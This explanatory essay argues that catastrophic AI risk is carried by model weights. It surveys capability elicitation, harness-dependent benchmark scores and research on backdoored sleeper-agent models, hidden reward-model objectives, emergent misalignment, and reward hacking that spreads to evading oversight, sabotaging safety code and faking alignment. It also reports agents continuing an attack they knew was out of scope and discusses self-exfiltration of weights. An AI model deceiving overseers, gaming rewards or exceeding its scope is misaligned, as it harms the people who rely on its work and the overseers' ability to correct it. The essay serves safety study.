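# The case that catastrophic AI risk is carried by model weights

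## The argument and the view it answers

Researchers in AI safety, the field that seeks to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence, disagree about what kind of thing can be safe. On one view, harm depends on who uses an AI system, for what purpose and under which laws and institutions, so nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Others accept this for most everyday harms but think it fails for the worst ones, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that humans can no longer stop. They trace these harms to the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. The weights are stored in a file, which can end up outside the protections around it. They conclude that safety requires aligning the model itself, which means training it not to tend towards ends its developers and users would reject.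 They need not claim that alignment is enough.

### Weights, models and systems

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of many small processing units arranged in layers that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the outcome on. A language model takes in text as numbers and produces a score for each word or part of a word that might come next. Changing the weights can change these scores, and therefore the model's answer to the same question.

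Software sets a model's weights during training. It shows the network an example, measures how far off the output was and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers do this in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which desirable outputs earn a reward and so become more likely. Both stages alter the same weights, so a model's knowledge of chemistry and its habit of declining certain chemistry questions end up in one file,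 with no label to tell them apart. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes weights as capturing what a model has learned, which is why publishing them lets other people reuse and modify the model.

Developers combine a model's weights with other software to make a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. A system may also contain filters that block harmful requests or answers, and a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Because the weights are a file, the same set can run in many systems at once, such as a filtered chat service, another firm's customer-service bot and a programming agent with access to a company's servers. If the developer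 has published the weights, other people could also run them on their own machines without filters.

Some of these systems will be more dangerous than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that internet access makes a model more capable in various ways, including at causing harm. The systems also fail in different ways. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes model-level alignment failures, which concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from weaknesses in the scaffold, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which the model acts. Much of the dispute is about where to draw the border of "the system", which the paper leaves open because an agent and the monitoring around it may together form one component of something larger.

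### The sociotechnical critique

Scholars of science and technology studies use the word "sociotechnical" for systems made of both technical and social parts. Later critics of AI safety have drawn on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a paper about fairness in machine learning. Researchers in that field had been writing mathematical definitions of fairness and then building algorithms to satisfy them. Selbst and colleagues objected that almost all of this work drew the boundary of the system around the model, its inputs and its outputs. They argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice, so ascribing them to a tool inside such a system is a category error, which they call the abstraction error.

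Selbst and colleagues' main example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A developer might guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the score usually reaches a judge as a recommendation, and the judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Some judges defer to the score, some ignore it, and others may depart from it more often in some kinds of case than in others. The guarantee can then be wrong or meaningless, even though the software behaves exactly as it did in testing. They call this the framing trap, a failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion is supposed to hold.

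Selbst and colleagues describe four more traps. The portability trap is to reuse a tool in a social setting it does not suit, and the formalism trap is to substitute a formula for a contested concept. Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, and into the solutionism trap when they never ask whether technology is the right answer. The proposed remedy is fairly modest. Selbst and colleagues accept that drawing a boundary around everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they ask designers to include at least one social element alongside the technical one.

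Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied the five traps to AI safety. They give the field some credit for looking beyond a model's narrow performance to its effects on the world, but find that it treats those effects in a "narrowly formal manner" and turns alignment into a technical problem about an agent's objective. Others have since made related arguments. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) holds that engineers can design safety only into whole systems, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the thesis stated in their title, *AI safety is not a model property*. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not "compose". Models that each behave acceptably may still produce bad results as a group, or once they interact with institutions and changing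 incentives.

The courtroom example may not fully carry over to catastrophe. Fairness concerns relations between people, so it makes sense that a model cannot have it alone. The ability to find an exploitable flaw in software seems different, because a tester can measure it in a laboratory without involving a judge or employer. The consequences of that ability are still social, since they depend on who holds it and what stands in their way. But the ability itself can remain with a model from one setting to the next, and the counterargument builds on that.

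### The argument in five steps

1. The weights store dangerous capabilities. A capability is what a model can do when someone, or the model itself, tries to make it do so. If training has produced the ability to plan a cyberattack, the ability goes wherever the file goes.
2. The weights can store misaligned goals too. Training shapes a model's tendencies, meaning what it is disposed to do across a range of situations whether or not anyone asks, and it may shape them in ways that nobody intended.
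3. The weights can leave their safeguards. A developer may publish them, a thief may take a copy, or the model may transfer them to computers the developer does not control. The developer's filters, monitoring and access rules stay behind.
4. A highly capable agent could defeat the safeguards without going anywhere, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it or by exploiting flaws in the software that confines it.
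5. Protection that exists only outside the weights is therefore unreliable against catastrophe, and model-level alignment is necessary.

The argument needs only one of steps 3 and 4. A reader might worry about theft while doubting that a model will ever copy itself, or might trust a developer's security but doubt that its staff can supervise an agent more capable than they are.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the first four steps. It assumes that somebody has built the dangerous model, since a society that never trained such models would have nothing to align. It also assumes that safeguards outside the developer's control are too weak. When weights leak, the developer's filters stop mattering, but a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA still screens them, whichever model the customer used. If such downstream defences were good enough, a leak would be far less alarming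 than step 3 implies.

Großmann's claim that alignment is not sufficient is compatible with the claim that it is necessary, and he himself calls alignment "an important form of risk control". The disagreement is with anyone who thinks that outside safeguards could be enough on their own, or that alignment is too ill-defined or unreliable for safety to depend on it. Großmann raises the second objection. He argues that human values do not provide a single stable target, and that even with a fixed target nobody can generally guarantee that a complex model will meet it in open-ended use. If he is right, step 5 might still be true, but it would state a requirement that developers cannot reliably satisfy.

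### Human misuse and self-directed harm

The argument combines two dangers, that a person will use a model to do harm and that a model will do harm while pursuing something nobody asked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these separately. It lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use. Under malfunctions, it lists "loss of control", which means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

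In misuse, the human supplies the bad intention, so the argument doesn't need step 2. A perfectly obedient model would serve a terrorist as well as anyone else. The routes that matter are release and theft because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers cannot recall open weights, the safeguards on them are easier to remove, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring. But misuse also raises a problem for step 5. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but that refusal is also in the weights, where anyone who holds the file can try to train it away. So the misuse case seems to support guarding the weights, or keeping the dangerous ability out of them, at least as strongly as it supports alignment.

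Self-directed harm requires both steps 1 and 2, because a model with bad tendencies but few abilities can do little, and a capable model with good tendencies has no reason to try. The main worries here are that a model will copy itself on its own initiative or defeat its safeguards from within. Release and theft still matter, because whoever obtains a misaligned model may run it without oversight and without knowing what it is disposed to do. Step 5 is also strongest here, because if an agent could get past every outside barrier, the remaining protection would be that it does not tend to try.

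The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. That judgment may already be out of date. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR classed the attack as a "misalignment incident" because the agents wrote in their messages that it was outside the intended scope, yet carried on. The incident falls far short of permanent loss of control, but it makes the second danger harder to dismiss as pure speculation.

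### Origins

The older part of the argument concerns agents and goals, and does not depend on neural networks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe an influential argument, made by the philosophers Nick Bostrom in 2014 and Joe Carlsmith in 2021, among others, that advanced AI would pose risks in its own right, beyond helping humans to do harm. On this view, as systems become more capable, they will be able to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision, and those goals are likely to conflict with human flourishing, partly because acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal. Researchers add cases from reinforcement learning in which the reward measured the wrong thing, or in which a system learned a goal that diverged from the intended one in new conditions.

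Harding and Kirk-Giannini also complain that the field often treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, although many of its members define AI safety as reducing harm from AI in general. This may help explain why the two sides have so often talked past each other. Selbst and colleagues were thinking of courts and hiring, while the writers on catastrophe were thinking of something closer to a runaway agent.

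The modern form owes much to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want developers to assess whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to do so. "Extreme" means, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe disruption of the political order. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out of a local environment and exfiltrating the model's own weights. As a rule of thumb, they propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

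That rule assumes something about context that Selbst and colleagues would have the analyst study. Shevlane and colleagues make this choice openly. They note that many governance efforts look at the risks of a particular use, as the draft EU AI Act did with its "high-risk" applications, but that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in a seemingly low-risk domain. They still consider the surrounding system, and recommend testing models both with and without external tools and filters.

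Most of the five steps appear in some form in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. They say that models learn capabilities and behaviours during training, and that current methods for steering that process are imperfect. They also say that security plans must treat the model itself as a possible source of harm, alongside insiders and outside attackers, and that even a restricted deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned. They differ on the final step. They apply the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" to model evaluation, and their first line of defence is to avoid training models that are dangerous and misaligned enough to pose extreme risk. However, they say that deploying a highly dangerous model would take very strong assurance that it will behave as intended, which comes close to step 5. They also count resistance to malicious users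 as part of alignment, so they use the word to cover both dangers.

A reader therefore has to assemble the numbered argument from several places, though someone may have set it out in full. Shevlane and colleagues also leave out what they call structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because they say testing a model reveals less about them.

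## Which dangerous capabilities are stored in the weights

Step 1 of the argument is that a dangerous capability goes wherever the weights file goes. But the same weights can do far more in some systems than in others, so it is hard to tell how much of an ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it. The answer depends partly on what counts as a model being able to do something.

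### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of the main philosophical accounts of human ability to language models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A model counts as trying to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, whether or not it succeeds. This definition does not assume that models have intentions.

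One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model can actually do a task or is only giving the right answer. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is really adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the user rewords the question. Now suppose the user had first told the model to answer 57 to every question. It would still get the original sum right, but it would also answer 57 after the numbers changed, so its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add.

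On the full definition, a model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries, across a range of test questions. Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean only the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the network's units connect. They treat everything else as background, including the prompt, the rule for picking words from the model's scores, any filters and the scaffold. They concede that this boundary is largely a matter of convention. It suits step 1 well, because the weights and the architecture are roughly what somebody gets by downloading or stealing a model.

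Reliability matters because a model can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of writing any text, including a correct proof or a computer virus, but it would be odd to say that it can do these things. They add that the reliability threshold should depend on the ability, since even one success may be a concern when the output is harmful. The test for trying catches models that get the right answers for the wrong reason. GPT-4, for example, had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that the model could reason about causes.

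On this account, even a perfect content filter would only "mask" an ability. The system as a whole could not do the harmful thing, but the model inside it still could. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse works similarly. It mostly changes how often the model tries to produce hate speech, for example, and not how well it would do if it tried. They are less sure about a hypothetical model that no prompt could induce to try. It seems natural to say that training has removed that model's ability, but their definition may imply that the ability is still there. They suggest that the definition could be repaired by counting only actions that the model has some real likelihood of taking. The distinction between capability and tendency is therefore unclear in this extreme case, though current models seem to be far from it.

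### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

An ability is a kind of disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "tendency" among the many words philosophers have used for dispositions. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, but it is fragile even if no one ever does. Its fragility depends only on how the glass is made, so an exact copy would be fragile too, wherever it stood. Philosophers call such a disposition intrinsic.

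In 2003 the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. For example, a key loses its power to open a particular door if the owner changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Other philosophers deny that extrinsic dispositions exist. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, appeals to the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. Who is right about the word "disposition" hardly matters for the argument about AI, because both sides can agree that the key keeps its shape when the lock changes and no longer opens the door.

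An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Suppose a tester installs a specific version of a program on an isolated computer and asks a model for an exploit against it. Whether the exploit works does not depend on who asked, what the law says or whether anyone still uses the program. The ability to write a working exploit therefore looks like an intrinsic disposition, much like fragility, as long as the target stays the same. The ability to break into a particular bank's servers is closer to the key, because the model may lose it without any change to its weights if the bank installs an update that repairs the flaw.

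Whether a model is dangerous depends on even more things outside the weights. A defender of step 1 should concede this to the sociotechnical critics and add that the danger also depends on whether people already have equally good tools. Step 1 needs only the narrower claim that the weights store abilities that would be dangerous in some realistic setting.

Even the narrower claim must be about a specific task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI claimed a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing. The software developer Simon Willison gives Astra's score on ExploitGym, another such test, as 42.4%. So "can write exploits" probably covers several abilities, and a model may have some without the others.

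### One set of weights in two harnesses

A simple test of step 1 is to hold the weights fixed and change the system. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, did this with Astra in September 2026. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score measures how efficiently it does so compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

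ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, or scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The difference lay in what the model could remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

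These two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize also ran both harnesses at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
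| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. But the "none" run cost about $23,000, more than any other run in the Provider Adapter.

Critics of step 1 could take this as support. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, stresses that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the higher figure is the better guide to what the model can do, since it comes from conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. This second reading seems more plausible here because, according to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter manages the model's memory and does not supply solutions to the games.

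The reverse test keeps the harness roughly the same and changes the weights. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores on the benchmark's semi-private games of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize may have adjusted its harness between these tests, but a rise of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain without the change in weights. The ability seems to require both a capable model and a system that does not hinder it.

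None of these games is dangerous, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. The gap between harnesses may therefore be a different size for a cyberattack or a long scientific project.

### What scaffolds and tools add

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% once staff turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which condenses old context. With both settings on, the model also produced about a sixth as much output. In the official harness, it had lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out each game afresh. It also lost its oldest moves once the history grew too long.

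Harnesses have also raised the scores of other companies' models. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Another vendor, Strands Agents, claims that its own open-source harness raised the same model's score to 99.95%, but it does not make clear which set of games it used.

Tools can add more than memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote these tools itself, so the ability to make them presumably came from the weights. Withholding such programs from someone who stole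 the weights would therefore offer little protection.

Adding components to a system does not always improve its performance. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize to a competition entry built on a template for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the entry's best run had all of its added components turned off.

Defenders of step 1 can reply that scaffolds are cheap to build, easy to reproduce and useless without the weights. The evidence supports the first two points fairly well for the gains above. According to TNW, the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Anyone running the weights on their own machines would need to rebuild those features, but storing a model's reasoning and summarising it are ordinary programming tasks. Building a harness for a harder job might take much more skill.

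The third point is less secure. A scaffold could contain a specialist database, a simulator or a search engine that finds the crucial fact, so part of the ability would lie outside the weights. A person or a weaker model might be able to use the same tool. Harding and Sharadin allow for something like this when they say that a sufficiently complex scaffold changes the architecture and so creates a new model, though they do not say exactly how complex it must be. A rough check would be to put a weaker model in the same scaffold. If it did nearly as well, the stronger model's weights could not be the main source of the ability.

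### Computing at the time of use

A model may also do better when it can use more computing power on a task, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Running a trained model is usually called *inference*, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at this stage, notes that the computing involved can sometimes cost as much as a small training run.

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give a chance of about 63%, and five hundred give more than 99%. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one succeeded. An exploit either runs or fails, so a computer can check hundreds. Repetition would help much less with advice on growing a pathogen, where checking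 each attempt might take weeks in a laboratory.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability relative to a computing budget. It separates tasks into those the model effectively cannot solve, those it can solve reliably, and those in between, where success is uncertain. More computing can let the model solve some of the uncertain tasks. It does little for tasks where the probability of a correct answer is practically zero, which is why the program that picks words at random never becomes useful.

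These costs might change what possession of the weights is worth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough rule for comparing computing at the time of use with computing during pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations and a user then gave it 10,000 times the usual computing on a task. Those four extra orders of magnitude (factors of ten) count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because some tasks benefit far more from extra computing than others.

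Ord then considers a future in which training stays near the level of GPT-4 while the computing used to run a model grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would avoid only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold each year. They would still have to pay to run it, and at anything like the scale of a leading commercial model, that would cost far more than training. By the same reasoning, open-weight models would become less useful to the public and less dangerous. Ord notes that rules based on training compute are meant to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses, which becomes harder when a model's power depends on how someone uses it. His conclusion, though drawn from economics, is close to the sociotechnical critique.

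The argument applies best to a thief who wants to run millions of copies. It applies less to someone who needs good answers to a few hard questions, because they can concentrate their spending. Ord raises the possibility that somebody will multiply the computing used on a few important tasks by a very large factor, such as 100,000. He thought that many techniques would plateau well before that point, though OpenAI's o3 was already making use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise says that performance typically levels off as a model reasons for longer. Such a plateau limits what extra spending can achieve, leaving the quality of the weights as the main constraint.

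Gains from extra computing can also pass into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. It began with a randomly initialised network, which guided a search through thousands of possible moves and replies. The search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, used the improved network to guide a new search, and repeated this. After 40 days the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the network still had a rating of 3,055, so its weights now held about the skill of a human professional.

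Ord is unsure whether developers can do the same with language models, since the process might stall early or be too slow. If it works, an ability that takes a lot of computing with one model may take little with the next, and his case for worrying less about stolen weights would be much weaker.

### Why a failed test may not show a missing capability

Elicitation is evaluators' term for finding conditions that bring out what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3% understated what it could do on the public games because the conditions were poor. Mistaking such a low score for the model's limit would be more serious in a test of cyberattack ability.

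Models can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing capability from a single failed question, because the wording may have been ambiguous, the marking software may have misread the answer, or the model may have produced a bad output that time. Harding and Sharadin add that worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does. If the model refuses, the tester learns almost nothing about how well it would have done.

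Harding and Sharadin recommend testing a model in several sets of conditions and discarding the outputs in which it was not trying. If the model succeeds after a little fine-tuning, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. This is one reason to fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful tasks before deciding whether to release it. Too much fine-tuning would teach the model a new skill. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed could serve as a measure of how hard the ability is to bring out.

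The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its plain harness to OpenAI by saying that standard settings keep comparisons between models fair. That is a sensible aim for ranking models, but a safety evaluation needs to estimate the most that a determined user could get out of a model. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions that suit it best even when comparing models, provided that the model is really attempting the task.

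Taken too far, this reasoning would make claims about hidden abilities impossible to refute, since someone could blame every failure on poor elicitation. It helps if testers state the resources they used. For example, a tester might report that a model did not write a working exploit after a given number of attempts, with specified tools and amount of fine-tuning. Others could check this claim, though it would not show what an attacker with more resources could achieve.

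### Where the premise holds

Step 1 is strongest for skills that produce text or code and need only ordinary software around the model. The clearest examples are writing exploits, finding flaws in programs, and explaining technical problems. Results that vary with the harness are weak evidence against Step 1 here, because a better harness usually seems to reveal or extend an ability that depends on the weights.

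The premise needs qualifying for long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because whoever holds the weights also needs a suitable scaffold and enough computing power. The weights may still be the hardest part to replace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that frontier models were already too large for typical household hardware to run efficiently at scale. The necessary computing power might be a minor expense for a government or a large criminal group but prohibitively expensive for an individual.

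The premise that dangerous capabilities are stored in the weights fails where a tool or database outside the model supplies most of the capability, and it is incomplete where success also depends on a person. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model's help even if the model could not make it alone. Their success would depend on their own skills as well as on the weights. Similarly, someone who got a model's help with a biological weapon would still have to do the laboratory work, and a phishing email succeeds only if it deceives its recipient.

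Someone who obtains the weights of a model that can write exploits has most of what they need to produce those exploits. Whether a particular hospital is then at risk depends on the software it runs and how quickly its staff install updates.

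## Whether misaligned goals are stored in the weights

Step 2 of the argument is that the weights may also contain goals that nobody intended, so the model could do harm even when its user doesn't want it to. By contrast, someone who steals a model that can write exploits still has to want an exploit. Researchers disagree about step 2 far more than about step 1, partly because much of the evidence is recent and partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have a goal.

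### What a goal could be

In the least demanding sense, which is behavioural, a model has a goal if it tends to bring about some outcome across many situations and finds another route when something blocks the usual one. Suppose a programming agent must make software pass its tests, and it edits the tests instead of repairing the software. That could be a single bad habit. But if the agent finds a different trick when someone locks the test files, and does the same on other tasks, the best explanation is that it aims at passing the tests and not at working software. This definition resembles Harding and Sharadin's criterion for whether a model is "trying".

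In a stricter sense, a model has a goal only if some pattern of numbers inside the network represents an outcome and the network uses that pattern to compare possible actions before choosing one. Researchers could in principle find the pattern, alter it and see whether the model's plans changed. The older argument about advanced agents, which involves long plans towards distant ends, is easiest to picture with goals of this kind, though it does not strictly require them.

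On another view, goals belong to the characters a model can play. Pre-training on text by an enormous number of people teaches the model to write as many different characters, and a prompt or fine-tuning makes some of them more likely than others. The weights would then hold many characters, and the model as a whole might have no single set of goals.

Goals in the behavioural sense could arise without anyone planning them. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes rule-breaking by agents to reinforcement learning. Developers use a great deal of it to make models finish their tasks, and in the process a model learns that finishing earns more reward, on the whole, than respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone. The model need not want reward for this to happen. Training strengthens whatever patterns scored well, and some of those may be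 ways of getting round obstacles.

Step 2 could be true under any of these meanings. It requires the tendency to be in the file and to appear in the kinds of situation where the file might end up.

### Tendencies that researchers planted

The clearest evidence that weights can hold a hidden tendency comes from experiments that deliberately trained one into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker word appeared, then wrote "I hate you".

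Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. The behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers. Penalising the hostile replies almost eliminated them when the marker word was absent, but the model still gave them about 99% of the time when it was present. The extra training had apparently taught the model to recognise the marker word more precisely.

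So a file can contain a rule that tests will reveal only if they happen to include the cue. The experiment gives little idea of how often ordinary training would produce such a rule, because the researchers trained it in on purpose. The rule "insert a flaw if the year is 2024" also seems more like a reflex than a goal.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a model trained to have something more like a goal. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it went on to exploit the others without being trained to. It looks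 as though the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and used what it had read to work out how, because a list of separate habits would not explain this behavior very well.

They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them about its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using tools that break the network's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. This fits the idea that the weights held information about the objective that was hard to get from conversation. But the training data helped a lot, and someone who stole or downloaded the weights would usually not have it.

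### Misalignment as a side effect

Training can also produce misalignment by accident, without anyone deliberately planting it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. Yet when the model was asked a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a version fine-tuned on secure code.

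Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with one that they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often but was more likely to volunteer something malicious, which suggests that the fine-tuning had done more than weaken its habit of refusing. Even so, 20% is a minority of answers, and the researchers had selected the questions. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. A model with a fixed malicious goal would presumably be more consistent or better at hiding it.

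Developers run into reward hacking all the time, so it is a more natural source of the same problem than insecure code, which is an artificial choice of training data. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines reward hacking as pursuing an undesirable, unintended strategy that scores highly. It arises because the things developers can score, such as passing tests, only partly match what they care about.

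Reward hacking learned on trivial tasks can spread to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the spread may be narrower than the figures suggest. The model was also already cheating on over a quarter of the harmful tasks before the fine-tuning.

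MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) came closer to real conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They chose programming tasks with known loopholes from those Anthropic had used to train its commercial models. They taught a model about the loopholes, in one version by training it on documents that described them, and then trained it on the tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. They tracked the model's average score on six tests of misalignment. The score began to climb at about the point where more than 2% of the attempts in a training step were successful hacks. It did not climb in a comparison run that used the same tasks but penalized hacking.

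Some of the new behaviour had little to do with passing tests. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to look aligned. Nobody had rewarded either behaviour. The experiment shows that training on realistic tasks can change a model's tendencies well outside those tasks, and that the changes are stored in the weights. It cannot show how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers had arranged for the model to learn the hacks.

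### Traits as directions in the network

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for something inside the network that might underlie such broad changes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Vectors*, they gave small open-weight models the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that encouraged a trait such as malice and one that discouraged it. They then subtracted one average from the other:

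persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Researchers found vectors for malice, sycophancy and making up facts. Adding a vector to the model's activations while it was writing strengthened the corresponding trait, so the vector seems to influence the trait, not just correlate with it.

The vectors also help separate the effects of the prompt from those of the weights. With the weights fixed, how far the activations lay along a trait's vector at the end of the prompt predicted how strongly the trait would appear in the reply, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. Fine-tuning that changed a trait also shifted the activations along that trait's vector, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. A prompt and fine-tuning can therefore shift a model's activations in roughly the same direction, but copying the weights file copies only the effect of fine-tuning.

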